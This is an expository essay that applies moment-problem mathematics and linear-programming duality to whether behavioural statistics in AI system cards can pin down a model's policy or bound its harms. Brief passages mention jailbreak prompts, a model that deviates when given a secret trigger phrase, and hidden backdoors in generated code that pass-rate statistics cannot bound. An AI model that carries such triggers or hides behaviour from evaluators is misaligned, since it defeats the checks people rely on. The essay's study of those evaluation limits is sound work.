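# Can a finite set of behavioural summary statistics pin down an AI policy?

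## What are behavioural summary statistics, and what could they determine?

Behavioural summary statistics are numbers that describe how an AI model responds, on average, to a collection of inputs. One example is the refusal rate, which is the share of requests that a model declines. Developers publish dozens of these statistics when they release a model, mostly in a document called a system card, and customers and regulators rely on them to judge whether the model is safe to use. Each statistic combines many responses into one number, so two models that behave differently can have the same value. How different they can be, and whether more statistics would reveal the difference, are partly mathematical questions.

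Mathematicians have studied the general form of this question, called the moment problem, since the nineteenth century. The problem is to determine whether only one probability distribution could have produced a given list of averages. The theorems concern distributions of any kind, and few papers apply them to AI models. Applying them takes only a little algebra but requires exact definitions.

### Policies, test functions and averages

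A *policy* is the rule that gives, for each input, the probability of each response the model may produce. The input is everything the model reads before it responds, including the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's words. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If a toy model receives only two prompts, A and B, and can only refuse or comply, its policy consists of two numbers, the probability that it refuses A and the probability that it refuses B. Real policies are much larger. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) can write 10^5000 different texts of 1,000 tokens, and its policy assigns a probability to every one of them, separately for each input.

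A *test function* assigns a number to an input and a response. The simplest kind gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. A *summary statistic* is the average of a test function over a stated distribution of inputs and the model's responses to them. Write D(x) for the probability that the test presents input x, π(y | x) for the probability that the policy then gives response y, and f(x, y) for the test function. The statistic is

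S = Σ D(x) π(y | x) f(x, y),

where the sum runs over all inputs and all responses. If the test presents A and B equally often, and the toy model always refuses A and refuses B nine times in ten, then S = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95, a refusal rate of 95%.

Most familiar scores fit this formula. A wrongful-refusal rate differs from a refusal rate only in D, which covers requests that deserve an answer. For an accuracy score, the inputs are questions and the test function is 1 when the response matches the correct answer.

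Mathematicians call the average of a test function a *moment*. In the classical case there is no input, only a number drawn at random, and the test functions are the number's powers. The first moment is the average of the number, and the second is the average of its square. Suppose the number can be 0, 1 or 2 and its average is 1. It might always be 1, or it might be 0 half the time and 2 the other half. The average of the square is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Because the number has only three possible values, its first two moments determine its distribution.

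An AI policy fits the same scheme because D and π jointly define a distribution over pairs of an input and a response, and S is a moment of that distribution. The evaluator chooses D and f, so the only unknowns in the formula are the probabilities π(y | x), each multiplied by a known constant. A summary statistic is therefore linear in the policy. If a model tossed a fair coin before each response to choose between acting as model 1 and model 2, its score would be exactly halfway between theirs. Each published figure gives one linear equation in an astronomical number of unknowns.

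When a test scores a whole conversation, the "response" must mean the model's entire series of replies. The statistic is linear in the probabilities of such series, but not in the probabilities of single replies, because those are multiplied together to give the probability of a series.

### Figures from two system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model released in September, reports several behavioural summary statistics. To measure the harmless response rate, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and calculated the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the harm. The rate was 94.67%, with a margin of 0.73 points, when the model ran without a system prompt. The over-refusal rate, the share of benign but sensitive requests that the model declined,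 was 0%.

When Anthropic repeated the tests with the system prompt of its consumer product, claude.ai, the harmless response rate rose to 99.53% and the over-refusal rate to 0.34%. The model's weights were the same in both runs, but each input in the second run began with a page of instructions, and the failure rate on harmful requests fell more than elevenfold. We can therefore learn rather little about a policy from a rate reported without a description of its inputs.

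The test function matters as much. Anthropic reports that it deliberately grades responses to harmful requests conservatively. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but described how to inject more safely, and the grading counted many responses of this sort as failures even when they discouraged drug use. The 94.67% is an average of the grader's verdicts, so how well it measures harmlessness depends on how far one agrees with the grader.

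A test function can take more than two values. On AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that the model must answer from memory, a correct answer counts +1, an incorrect one −1 and an abstention 0. The model's average was 0.57. A model could get that average by answering 57% of the questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by answering every question and getting 78.5% right. The card reports a smaller difference of this kind between the model and the earlier Claude Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher, within the margin of error, but abstained more often and gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. The net score doesn't show that difference, which might matter a good deal to a doctor or lawyer who relied on the answers.

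A refusal rate depends strongly on which inputs are tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports refusal rates on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Sol's rate should not be read as the chance that it would refuse an ordinary user who asked for malware. Similarly, OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

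### Group rates count, calibration errors do not

Developers often break an overall rate down by topic or language. A rate within a group is also a summary statistic if the evaluator knows the group's share of the inputs, because dividing by a known constant preserves linearity. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts in a test concern child safety, and the test function gives 1 for a harmless response to one of those 50 and 0 otherwise. If the function's average over the whole test is 0.0495, the harmless rate within the group is 0.0495 divided by 0.05, or 99%.

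A rate becomes a ratio of two averages, rather than a single average, when the model's own behaviour determines which cases it covers. Accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer is an example, because the number of those questions depends on the policy. Such a rate still gives a usable equation. If the model gets 80% of its attempted answers right, then a test function worth 0.2 for a correct answer, −0.8 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention must average exactly zero.

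Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the usual measure of calibration error can't be written as the average of a test function. It sorts answers into bins by the model's stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. Suppose two models always say they are 70% sure, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Each has a calibration error of 10 points. A model that chose between them by coin toss would be right 70% of the time, so its error would be zero. If calibration error were the average of a test function, the mixture would also score 10. The absolute value causes this problem, so an evaluator could get linear equations by publishing the signed gap for each bin and the bin's share of the answers.

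### Three things an evaluator might want to know

The *feasible set* is the set of all policies with the given values of the statistics. In the toy case, with a refusal rate of 95% across A and B, it contains every policy whose two refusal probabilities add up to 1.9. One such policy always refuses A and refuses B 90% of the time, another does the reverse, and the rest fall between these two. A set of statistics is *determinate* when its feasible set has exactly one member. A refusal rate of exactly 100% would be determinate for the toy model, because only the policy that always refuses both prompts has that rate.

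The most ambitious use of summary statistics would be to determine the whole policy. That requires a determinate set of statistics, and the 95% figure is not one, even though the toy policy has only two unknowns.

An evaluator may want to know only the rate of one behaviour. The statistics determine that rate if it is the same for every policy in the feasible set, even if those policies differ in other ways. For example, if a developer publishes the shares of correct answers and abstentions on a factual test, readers can calculate the share of wrong answers, because the three add up to 100%, but they can't tell which questions the model got wrong.

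A more modest aim is to rule out a class of bad policies. The feasible set can then contain any number of policies, with different rates of the bad behaviour, as long as none of them belongs to that class. In the toy example, we could call a policy bad if it complies with either prompt more than 10% of the time. The average refusal rate of 95% excludes every such policy, because the two refusal probabilities add up to 1.9 and neither can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.9. The evaluator can therefore rule out these bad policies without identifying the actual policy or its refusal rate on A. An average refusal rate of 50% would not exclude a policy that always complies with A.

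Ruling out a class of policies requires the least information. Someone who knows the policy can compute the rate of any behaviour on the tested inputs, and someone who knows the rate can check it against a limit, but a bound on the rate is enough to show that the limit is respected. How much easier ruling out is depends on the class, since ruling out every policy except the one the designers intended is the same as determining the policy.

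All three aims concern what the model does, and even complete knowledge of its policy may not reveal its goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a degree and kind of irrationality in pursuing it, and that choosing the simplest combination does not identify the right one.

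### Exact values, estimates and untested inputs

The definitions use a statistic's exact value, but an evaluator can only estimate it from a limited number of responses. If a model refuses 950 of 1,000 independently drawn requests, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, and true rates between roughly 93.5% and 96.5% are compatible with the result. Each equation therefore becomes a range of allowed values, which makes the feasible set larger.

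This matters most at the extremes, where exact values would be the most informative. An over-refusal rate of exactly 0% would mean that the model never declines any of the benign prompts in the test. An observed 0% is weaker evidence, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would still get through 3,000 independent trials without a wrongful refusal about one time in twenty. Running more trials takes more computing and narrows the margin of error, but it does not remove the ambiguity that remains even when the values are exact.

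D also limits what the statistic can determine. Where D(x) is zero, the term for input x drops out of the formula, so the policy on that input can be anything without changing the statistic. Anthropic's harmful requests were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, so the resulting rate logically places no constraint on how the model answers in Swahili. It is reasonable to expect a model that refuses in seven languages to refuse in an eighth, but that expectation rests on a belief about how models generalise, not on the statistic. The same holds for any other difference between the test inputs and the inputs the model receives in use. "Determining the whole policy" can therefore only mean determining it on the inputs that the test can produce.

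It also has to be clear which system's policy is being tested. Both companies ran these safety tests on the model without the additional safeguards used in production, such as classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, so the figures describe the policy of the model alone. Users interact with the model and its safeguards together, and that combined system has its own policy and statistics.

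## When do finitely many statistics leave only one policy?

Schmüdgen's *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem* (2020) calls recovering a distribution from a finite list of averages a *truncated moment problem*. Recovering a policy from a system card is such a problem, because the card lists finitely many averages of that policy. If the values are exact, the tested model's policy matches the list. Whether any other policy matches depends mainly on the number of test functions and on whether the values are extreme.

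### Matching averages with a few outcomes

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's responses are 300 words long on average and that the square of the length averages 100,000. Real responses would probably have hundreds of different lengths, but a model that wrote exactly 200 words half the time and 400 words the other half would have the same two averages.

Hans Richter proved in 1957 that, for any distribution and any m test functions with finite averages, at most m outcomes with positive weights can reproduce all m averages. The test functions need not be continuous or have any other special form. If the constant 1 is included alongside K statistics, the weights must add up to 1, so some distribution on at most K + 1 outcomes gives the same K values as the original. di Dio (2023), in *The Early History of Moment Problems and Non-Negative Polynomials with Gaps*, credits Richter with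 the first fully general proof, though he thinks Rogosinski and Rosenbloom also have a claim to the theorem's name.

In most cases, Richter's theorem rules out a unique policy. By the theorem, some distribution on at most K + 1 outcomes has the same K statistics as the true distribution. If the true distribution covers more than K + 1 outcomes, the two must differ.

### The exact condition for uniqueness

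*The Multidimensional Truncated Moment Problem* (di Dio and Schmüdgen, 2017) gives the exact condition in Theorem 18. An outcome is *possible* if some matching distribution gives it a positive probability. Test functions, which here include the constant 1, are *independent* if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The matching distribution is unique if and only if there are no more possible outcomes than there are independent test functions on those outcomes.

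If there are more possible outcomes than independent test functions, linear algebra lets us assign numbers, not all zero, to finitely many possible outcomes so that every test function's values on those outcomes, weighted by the numbers, sum to zero. Because the constant 1 is a test function, the numbers add up to zero. Averaging several matching distributions gives one in which all these outcomes have positive probability. We can then add a small nonzero multiple of the numbers to the outcomes' probabilities without making any negative. The total stays at 1 and every statistic keeps its value, so a second distribution matches. If there are instead as many independent functions as possible outcomes, then for each possible outcome, some weighted sum of the functions equals 1 on that outcome and 0 on the others. The average of that sum is the outcome's probability, so the statistics determine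 it.

Applying the condition requires knowing which outcomes are possible. Theorem 15 of the same paper shows that every outcome is possible when the values are *interior*, meaning that they can move slightly in any direction and still be achievable. This is because setting aside a tiny probability for any outcome only slightly shifts the averages required of the remainder, so they are still achievable. By Corollary 20, uniqueness at interior values therefore requires at least as many independent test functions as there are outcomes in total. Corollary 19 applies even when nobody knows whether the values are interior. If a matching distribution gives positive probability to more outcomes than there are independent functions, it is not the only match.

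This is why two moments were enough for the random number that can be 0, 1 or 2. Together with the constant, they make three independent functions for three outcomes. If the average is 0, however, the number must be 0, so the average alone is enough.

### Counting the statistics that a policy requires

Di Dio and Schmüdgen's result applies directly to pairs of a prompt and a response, though they do not discuss AI policies. Suppose a test contains n prompts, each with a known positive frequency D(x), and the model can give k responses to each, making nk pairs. The evaluator already knows n averages, the prompt frequencies, so K further statistics give at most n + K independent functions. If the policy gives every response some probability, all nk pairs have positive probability, and by Corollary 19 the policy can be unique only if n + K is at least nk. Determining such a policy therefore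 takes at least n(k − 1) further statistics.

One can also prove this without the corollary, by constructing a change to the policy that leaves every statistic where it was. Let h(x, y) be the change in the probability of response y to prompt x. It has to satisfy

Σ h(x, y) = 0 for each prompt x, summing over responses, and

Σ D(x) h(x, y) f(x, y) = 0 for each of the K test functions f, summing over prompts and responses.

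The first condition keeps the probabilities for each prompt adding up to 1, and it leaves n(k − 1) of the numbers h(x, y) free. Each test function removes at most one degree of freedom, so if K is smaller than n(k − 1), some nonzero h satisfies all the equations. Since every response has positive probability, the evaluator can add a small multiple of h to the policy without making any probability negative, which gives a different policy with identical statistics.

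Conversely, n(k − 1) statistics are enough if they are independent in a slightly stronger sense: the only weighted sum of their test functions that depends on the prompt alone is the one with all weights zero. Then h = 0 is the only solution. For example, the probabilities of all but one response to each prompt meet this condition.

If a test has 1,000 prompts and the model can only refuse or comply, identifying its policy on that test takes 1,000 statistics, one refusal rate per prompt. If a developer publishes 50 rates from the test, the set of policies consistent with them has at least 950 dimensions. If the model can instead respond with any of the 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, identifying its policy takes about 10^5003 statistics.

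The change from one matching policy to another need not be small, because one can move along h until some response reaches probability zero.

The assumption that every response has some probability is realistic for a language model that samples from its full output distribution, because the usual final step, the softmax function, gives every token a positive probability. Some developers cut off unlikely tokens or always pick the most likely one, which leaves the policy with fewer possible responses. Let s(x) be the number of responses that have positive probability on prompt x. By Corollary 19, K statistics can determine the policy only if the sum of s(x) − 1 over all prompts is at most K. Such a policy is therefore random on at most K prompts.

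### Nearly deterministic substitutes

Even when the true policy is random on every prompt, some policy with the same K statistics is deterministic on all but at most K prompts. We can find such a policy by moving along a suitable h until one response reaches probability zero, then dropping that response and repeating with the rest. A suitable h exists whenever more than n + K responses are in use across all the prompts, because there are then more unknowns than equations. The procedure therefore ends with at most n + K responses. Each of the n prompts needs at least one, so at most K prompts can have two or more.

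Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 equally frequent prompts 95.05% of the time. A second model has the same overall refusal rate, but it always refuses 950 of the prompts, refuses one prompt half the time, and always complies with the other 49. An attacker using one of those 49 prompts would always succeed against the second model but would need about 20 attempts on average against the first.

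This is a case of a long-known mathematical fact about *extreme points*, the corners of a convex set, which do not lie between any two other members. According to *Extreme points and faces in the moment problem* (2026), each extreme point of a set of distributions with d fixed averages is concentrated on at most d + 1 outcomes. Control theorists use a version for policies that maximise a reward while keeping another quantity within a limit. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with one such limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one situation, and only between two actions. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) describes a policy with at most m surplus responses in total as a mixture of at most m + 1 deterministic policies. Any model's K statistics could therefore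 have come from a system that picks one of K + 1 deterministic policies at random for each request.

Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved around 1950 that if inputs vary continuously, so that no single input has positive probability, then for finitely many responses and finitely many statistics, every policy has a deterministic counterpart with exactly the same values. Suppose the input is a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and a model refuses half the time whatever the number is. Its refusal rate is ½. A second statistic is the average of a test function that equals the input for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and its value is ¼. A model that always refuses inputs between ¼ and ¾ and never refuses any others has the same two values. With more statistics, the deterministic policy has to switch between refusing and complying more often.

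Dai and Feinberg (2010), in *On Maximal Ranges of Vector Measures for Subsets*, give the exact statement and its limits. Edwards extended the theorem to a countably infinite set of responses, which would cover texts of any length, while Loeb and Sun found a counterexample in which the response can be any number from −1 to 1. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, proved a version for sequences of decisions, where each action influences the next situation. This version requires that no single situation has positive probability. Real prompts are strings of tokens, and some of them do have positive probability, so the theorem is an idealisation for language models. In practice the difference is slight, since with 50 statistics and a million prompts, the nearly deterministic policy needs randomness on at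 most 50 of the prompts.

### A score that determines a policy and a rate that does not

Suppose half the requests in a test are harmful and half are benign, and the model either refuses or complies with each. Let H be its average refusal rate on the harmful requests and B its average on the benign ones. The overall refusal rate is ½H + ½B. If this is 50%, then H + B = 1, and the model may correctly refuse only the harmful requests (H = 1, B = 0) or refuse only the benign ones (H = 0, B = 1).

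Suppose the evaluator now scores a decision as correct if the policy refuses a harmful request or complies with a benign one. The share of correct decisions is ½H + ½(1 − B), which is 100% only if H = 1 and B = 0. In a test with 1,000 prompts, a score of 100% also determines all 1,000 refusal probabilities, because any chance of a mistake on any prompt would lower the average.

A score of 99% gives H − B = 0.98. Since B lies between 0 and 0.02, the model refuses between 98% and 100% of harmful requests.

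| Policy | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Overall refusal rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Slightly lenient | 98% | 0% | 49% | 99% |
| Slightly strict | 100% | 2% | 51% | 99% |

When the score falls from 100% to 99%, the feasible set for 1,000 prompts grows from a single point to 999 dimensions. The set is still small in the sense that the refusal probabilities of any two policies in it differ by at most 2 percentage points on average, since each policy errs 1% of the time. But two policies can still make opposite decisions on a particular prompt, because a policy that is always wrong on 10 of the 1,000 prompts and never on the others also scores 99%.

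### Why extreme values are the exception

The count n(k − 1) does not apply to the perfect policy, which gives one of the two responses to each prompt a probability of zero. Its score is an *extreme* or *boundary* value, meaning that a change in some direction makes it unachievable. Here, no policy can score above 100%. Di Dio and Schmüdgen show that values are extreme exactly when some weighted sum of the test functions is never negative, is positive for at least one outcome, and has an average of zero. Because the sum is never negative, it can average zero only if every outcome for which it is positive has probability zero. In the example, the sum is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, so wrong decisions are excluded and one response per prompt remains.

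This argument depends on probabilities not being negative. If they could be, a model with H = 110% and B = 10% would also score 100%, and a perfect score would narrow down the policy no more than any other score. At interior values, this constraint doesn't make the policy unique, because there is room to adjust the probabilities in any direction that leaves the statistics unchanged.

The highest achievable value of a single statistic determines the policy on a test's prompts exactly when each prompt has only one response with the top mark. On a multiple-choice exam with one right letter per question, 100% accuracy determines which letter the model picks every time. Many different essays can earn full marks, so a perfect score on an essay test leaves the wording almost entirely open. Behaviour outside the test also stays open if nobody measures it. For example, a refusal rate of 100% on harmful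 requests does not determine how the model responds to benign ones.

The connection is tighter in the classical case, where the statistics are averages of the powers of a number in a bounded interval, up to any fixed power. Schmüdgen gives a theorem that these averages are extreme exactly when only one distribution has them. Suppose a model outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and both the confidence and its square average 0.5. A number in this range is never less than its square, and the two are equal only at 0 and 1. Since the averages are equal, the model outputs only 0 or 1, each half the time, so these two averages determine the whole distribution.

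A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every response some probability, so its score is never exactly perfect if any response is wrong. Other policies therefore always have the same score. In practice, it matters how close the score is to an extreme that only one policy can reach. A rate of 99.99% correct decisions nearly fixes what the model decides on average, but a 99.99% refusal rate on harmful requests alone leaves open how it treats benign ones.

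### Restricting the class of policies

So far, any assignment of probabilities to responses has counted as a policy, but an evaluator who can rule out most of them in advance may need far fewer statistics. Suppose every prompt has a known harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of refusal are known to rise linearly with that score. The policy then has two unknown parameters, the line's intercept and slope, and refusal rates at two different scores determine both. If the model refuses 5% of requests with score 0 and 95% of those with score 1, it must refuse about 81% of requests with score 0.75, even if the evaluator never tests any. This inference can fail if the assumption is false, as it is for a model that follows the rule except when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

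Knowing that a policy is deterministic can also help, depending on how often each prompt appears. If prompt A makes up two thirds of the test and prompt B one third, a refusal rate of two thirds means that a deterministic model refuses A and answers B. With 30 prompts, each twice as frequent as the one before, a single exact rate would determine the decision on every prompt, but the evaluator would need to know that rate to about one part in a billion. If all prompts are equally frequent, the rate gives only the number of prompts refused.

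A general result for classes with few parameters comes from systems biology. In *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*, Sontag studied systems whose behaviour depends on r unknown constants, such as the rates of chemical reactions in a cell. He proved that 2r + 1 randomly chosen experiments, measured exactly, distinguish any two settings of the constants that some experiment could distinguish. For a model of enzyme production with five unknown constants, 11 measurements suffice. The number comes from counting dimensions. A pair of settings has 2r coordinates, and each random experiment generally removes one dimension from the set of pairs not yet distinguished, so none remain after 2r + 1 experiments. Some systems cannot be identified with fewer experiments.

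The theorem applies to policies if the evaluator uses random test functions, drawing an independent random number for every pair of a prompt and a response. The resulting statistic depends smoothly on those numbers and, for many neural networks, on the weights. Sontag requires this dependence to be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes the function near every point, and he shows that the result fails without this condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks built from functions with kinks. For an analytic network with r weights, 2r + 1 random statistics determine the policy but not the weights, since different weights can produce the same policy. With a trillion weights, that would be about two trillion statistics, far fewer than 10^5003 but still too many to collect. The values would also have to be exact, because the statistics of two quite different policies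 might differ only in a distant decimal place.

Limits on memory can have a similar effect. One example is a deterministic machine that reads messages one at a time, answers each with a reply from a fixed list and has at most s internal states. If two such machines reply identically to every sequence of 2s − 1 messages, they reply identically to sequences of any length. To see why, we can pool the states of both machines, at most 2s in all, and group those that produce the same replies to every sequence of a given length. Adding one message to the length either splits a group or changes nothing, and once a step changes nothing, no later step does. There is one group at the start and there can never be more than 2s, so the splitting stops after at most 2s − 1 steps.

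If the intended machine also has at most s states, and the test includes every sequence of 2s − 1 messages, 100% agreement with the intended replies determines all future replies, even in conversations longer than any in the test. With ten possible messages, the test needs 100,000 sequences for three states and 10^19 for ten states. The result depends heavily on the limit on states, which excludes machines that behave well for a long time and then change. A machine that changed its behaviour after 1,000 identical messages would need about 1,000 states to count them. A language model can respond differently to every text in its context, and there are too many possible texts for the bound to be of practical use.

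## Which bad policies can be ruled out anyway?

A huge number of policies usually match the statistics in a system card, but an evaluator can still work out how harmful the worst of them is. If no matching policy causes a certain harm in more than 5% of interactions, then the tested model doesn't either, because it is one of those policies.

### The worst matching policy

Let h be a test function for the harm, for example 1 if a response helps with a crime and 0 otherwise. The evaluator wants the largest value of

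Σ D(x) π(y | x) h(x, y)

that any policy π can have if it also satisfies

Σ D(x) π(y | x) fₖ(x, y) = Sₖ for each of the K measured statistics.

The probabilities π(y | x) can't be negative and must add up to 1 for each prompt. Everything here is linear in the policy, so this is a *linear programme*, a well-understood kind of optimisation problem.

Mathematicians call the general version of this problem the generalised moment problem. *A survey of semidefinite programming approaches to the generalized problem of moments* (de Klerk and Laurent, 2018) describes it as finding the largest or smallest value one average can take over all distributions that have certain other averages. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (Ben-Michael, 2025) studies a problem close to the policy version, where the unknowns are also nonnegative numbers for each input, and applies it to the health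 effects of enrolling in Medicaid. Each constraint there concerns only one kind of input, so the problem splits into many small ones. But a refusal rate pools many prompts, so a policy can offset bad behaviour on one prompt with good behaviour on another.

### Certificates

Solving the programme directly would mean searching over an astronomical number of probabilities. Every linear programme has a *dual*, a second programme that approaches the same value from the other side, and here the dual has far fewer unknowns. Choose a weight wₖ for each test function and a number a(x) for each prompt so that

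a(x) + w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + … ≥ h(x, y) for every prompt x and response y.

The left-hand side is a *certificate*. It is never below h, so its average is never below the harm rate, whatever the policy. The evaluator can calculate that average from the prompt frequencies and the measured statistics, which gives

harm rate ≤ Σ D(x) a(x) + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …

The dual problem is to find the certificate with the lowest average. Once the weights are chosen, the best a(x) is the largest value, over all responses to x, of h minus the weighted sum, so the search is only over the K weights.

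In the toy example with a refusal rate of 95%, let the harm be complying with prompt A. The function that equals 1 when the model complies with either prompt and 0 when it refuses is a certificate, because complying with A is one way of complying. Its average is 5%, so the model complies with at most 10% of the requests for A, which is the limit found earlier. A policy that always refuses B and refuses A 90% of the time reaches this limit, so no certificate can give a lower one.

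Certificates can also combine statistics. If 2% of responses contain a factual error and 1% reveal private data, adding the two test functions shows that at most 3% have either problem.

The inequality has to hold for every possible response, including unseen ones. This is easy to check when the inequality follows from the definitions, as in both examples. But some harms have no logical connection to the measured behaviour. Suppose 99% of the programs a model writes pass their tests, and the harm is a hidden backdoor. A program can contain a backdoor whether or not it passes, so the best certificate is the constant 1, and the upper bound on the backdoor rate is 100%.

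### When the bound is exact

With finitely many prompts and responses, the lowest average of any certificate equals the harm rate of the worst matching policy. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its K statistics giving its position and its harm rate giving its height. A mixture of two policies lies on the line between their points, so the points form a convex solid with flat faces. The worst matching policy is the highest point of the solid directly above the measured statistics. A flat surface can rest on the solid there without cutting into it, and its slopes are the weights of the best certificate.

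De Klerk and Laurent give a theorem showing that the two values also agree for infinitely many outcomes if the test functions are continuous and the set of outcomes is closed and bounded. However, there may be no best certificate in that case. *Duality attainment and strict feasibility of the generalized moment problem* (Halaseh, Magron and Skomra, 2026) proves that, for polynomial test functions, a best certificate exists at interior values, and gives examples in which none exists at boundary values.

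In one of these examples, x is a number between 0 and 1, and x² averages exactly 0. Then x must always be 0, so its average is 0 too. A certificate for this would be a multiple of x² that is never below x, but no such multiple exists because x² is far smaller than x near zero. The function 1/(4m²) + m²x² is never below x, since the difference is (mx − 1/(2m))², and its average of 1/(4m²) approaches 0 as m grows. However, a large m puts a large weight on x², which magnifies any error in the measured average of x². If x² averages 0.0001 instead of 0, x can average 0.01.

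### Excluding a class without finding the policy

An upper bound of 5% on how often a policy causes the harm rules out every policy that causes it more often, no matter how many other policies still match the statistics.

The method also rules out as much as any analysis of the same statistics can. If an evaluator wants to exclude all policies with a harm rate above 3% but the exact worst case is 5%, then a policy with a 5% harm rate matches the statistics. To exclude it, the evaluator needs either another statistic or an assumption about which policies are plausible.

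Minimising the harm instead of maximising it gives the lowest rate of any matching policy, and mixtures of the best and worst policies produce every rate in between. The statistics determine the rate exactly when the lowest and highest rates are equal. When the statistics have interior values, this happens only if h is a weighted sum of the measured test functions, counting functions of the prompt alone as measured. If the two rates are equal, one such weighted sum is never below h, another is never above it, and both have the same average. The first sum minus the second is therefore never negative and averages zero. By di Dio and Schmüdgen's condition for extreme values, such a difference must be zero everywhere if the values are interior, so both sums equal h.

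The share of wrong answers on a factual test is such a sum, since it equals 1 minus the shares of correct answers and abstentions. The refusal rate on French prompts is not a multiple of the overall refusal rate, so the overall rate determines it only when the overall rate is 0% or 100%.

### Markov, Chebyshev and the value of another statistic

Some of the oldest inequalities in probability, including Markov's inequality, are certificates. Suppose a grader rates each response for harmfulness from 0 to 10 and the average is 0.2. The grade divided by 8 is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the grade is 8 or more. Its average is 0.2/8, so at most 2.5% of responses are graded 8 or more.

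Han, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, compare this kind of problem to a seesaw that pivots at the average. To get as much weight as possible onto the harmful side, you place it as near the pivot as the definition of harm allows and balance it with weight at the far end of the other side. Here, the worst policy gets a grade of exactly 8 on 2.5% of its responses and 0 on the rest. Chebyshev's original problem was also mechanical. He asked for the tightest limits on the weight of one segment of a rod of uneven density, given the rod's length, weight, centre of gravity and moment of inertia. His student Markov supplied the proof.

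The moment of inertia corresponds to the average of a square. Suppose a model estimates weights, and its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The squared error divided by 25 averages 1/25, and it is at least 1 whenever an estimate is off by 5 grams or more, so errors that large occur at most 4% of the time (Chebyshev's inequality). If only overestimates matter, Cantelli's inequality uses a slightly shifted parabola to lower the bound to 1/26, or about 3.8%, which some error distributions reach exactly.

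Adding a statistic can tighten the bound at some thresholds and leave it unchanged at others. *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the worst case when the average fourth power of the error also has a known limit. If that limit is 3, the value for a bell curve, the largest possible share of estimates at least 5 grams too high falls from 3.8% to 0.35%. For estimates at least 1.5 grams too high, the bound stays at 31%, because the previous worst-case distribution already satisfies the new limit. Even the improved bound is far above the rate for a true bell curve, which exceeds five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws. Most of that difference comes from the assumption about the curve's shape.

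### Harm concentrated in a small group

Suppose 1% of all interactions are harmful, and a group of users accounts for 2% of interactions. All the harm could fall on that group, making half of its interactions harmful. If the group accounts for only 0.5% of interactions, every one of them could be harmful, and the other half of the harm would fall outside the group. In general, if the overall harm rate is r, a group with share g can have a harm rate as high as r/g, capped at 100%. The two certificates for this bound are that the group's harmful interactions can't outnumber all harmful interactions, and can't outnumber the group's own interactions.

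Anthropic's harmless response rate of 94.67% is an average over prompts in seven languages. If the languages had equal shares of the prompts, this average alone wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 37% in one language and zero in the other six, though that would be surprising for a modern language model.

If the evaluator measures the 2% group directly and finds that 1% of its interactions are harmful, the limit for that group drops from 50% to 1%. The limits for its subgroups drop too. For a tenth of the group, or 0.2% of all traffic, the limit falls from 100% to 10%. But every interaction in a hundredth of the group could still be harmful. Each measurement bounds the harm rate in the group it covers and gives looser bounds for parts of that group, so the evaluator has to decide which groups matter before choosing the statistics.

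A group can also be defined by the model's own behaviour, such as all conversations in which it gives medical advice. The evaluator may not know what share of conversations belong to that group, in which case the harm rate within it is a ratio of two unknown averages. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (Van Eekelen, 2024) shows how to rescale the unknown distribution so that the problem becomes linear again, and derives the dual. The bounds can still be useless if the group may be very small. For example, if 1% of all conversations are harmful and as few as 1% might include medical advice, every conversation with medical advice could be harmful.

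### Damage without a ceiling

A harm rate measures how often harm occurs but not how severe it is. If one interaction in 10,000 causes $100 of damage, the expected damage is one cent per interaction. If that interaction causes $1 billion of damage instead, the expected damage is $100,000 per interaction, but the harm rate is the same.

If the damage from any one interaction is known to be at most M, then M times the harm indicator is a certificate, so the expected damage is at most M times the harm rate. Without a known ceiling there is no certificate, because refusal rates, error rates and similar statistics have test functions with a limited range, and no weighted sum of finitely many such functions can stay above a damage function that grows without limit. The only exception is when the harm rate is exactly zero, since the expected damage is then zero too.

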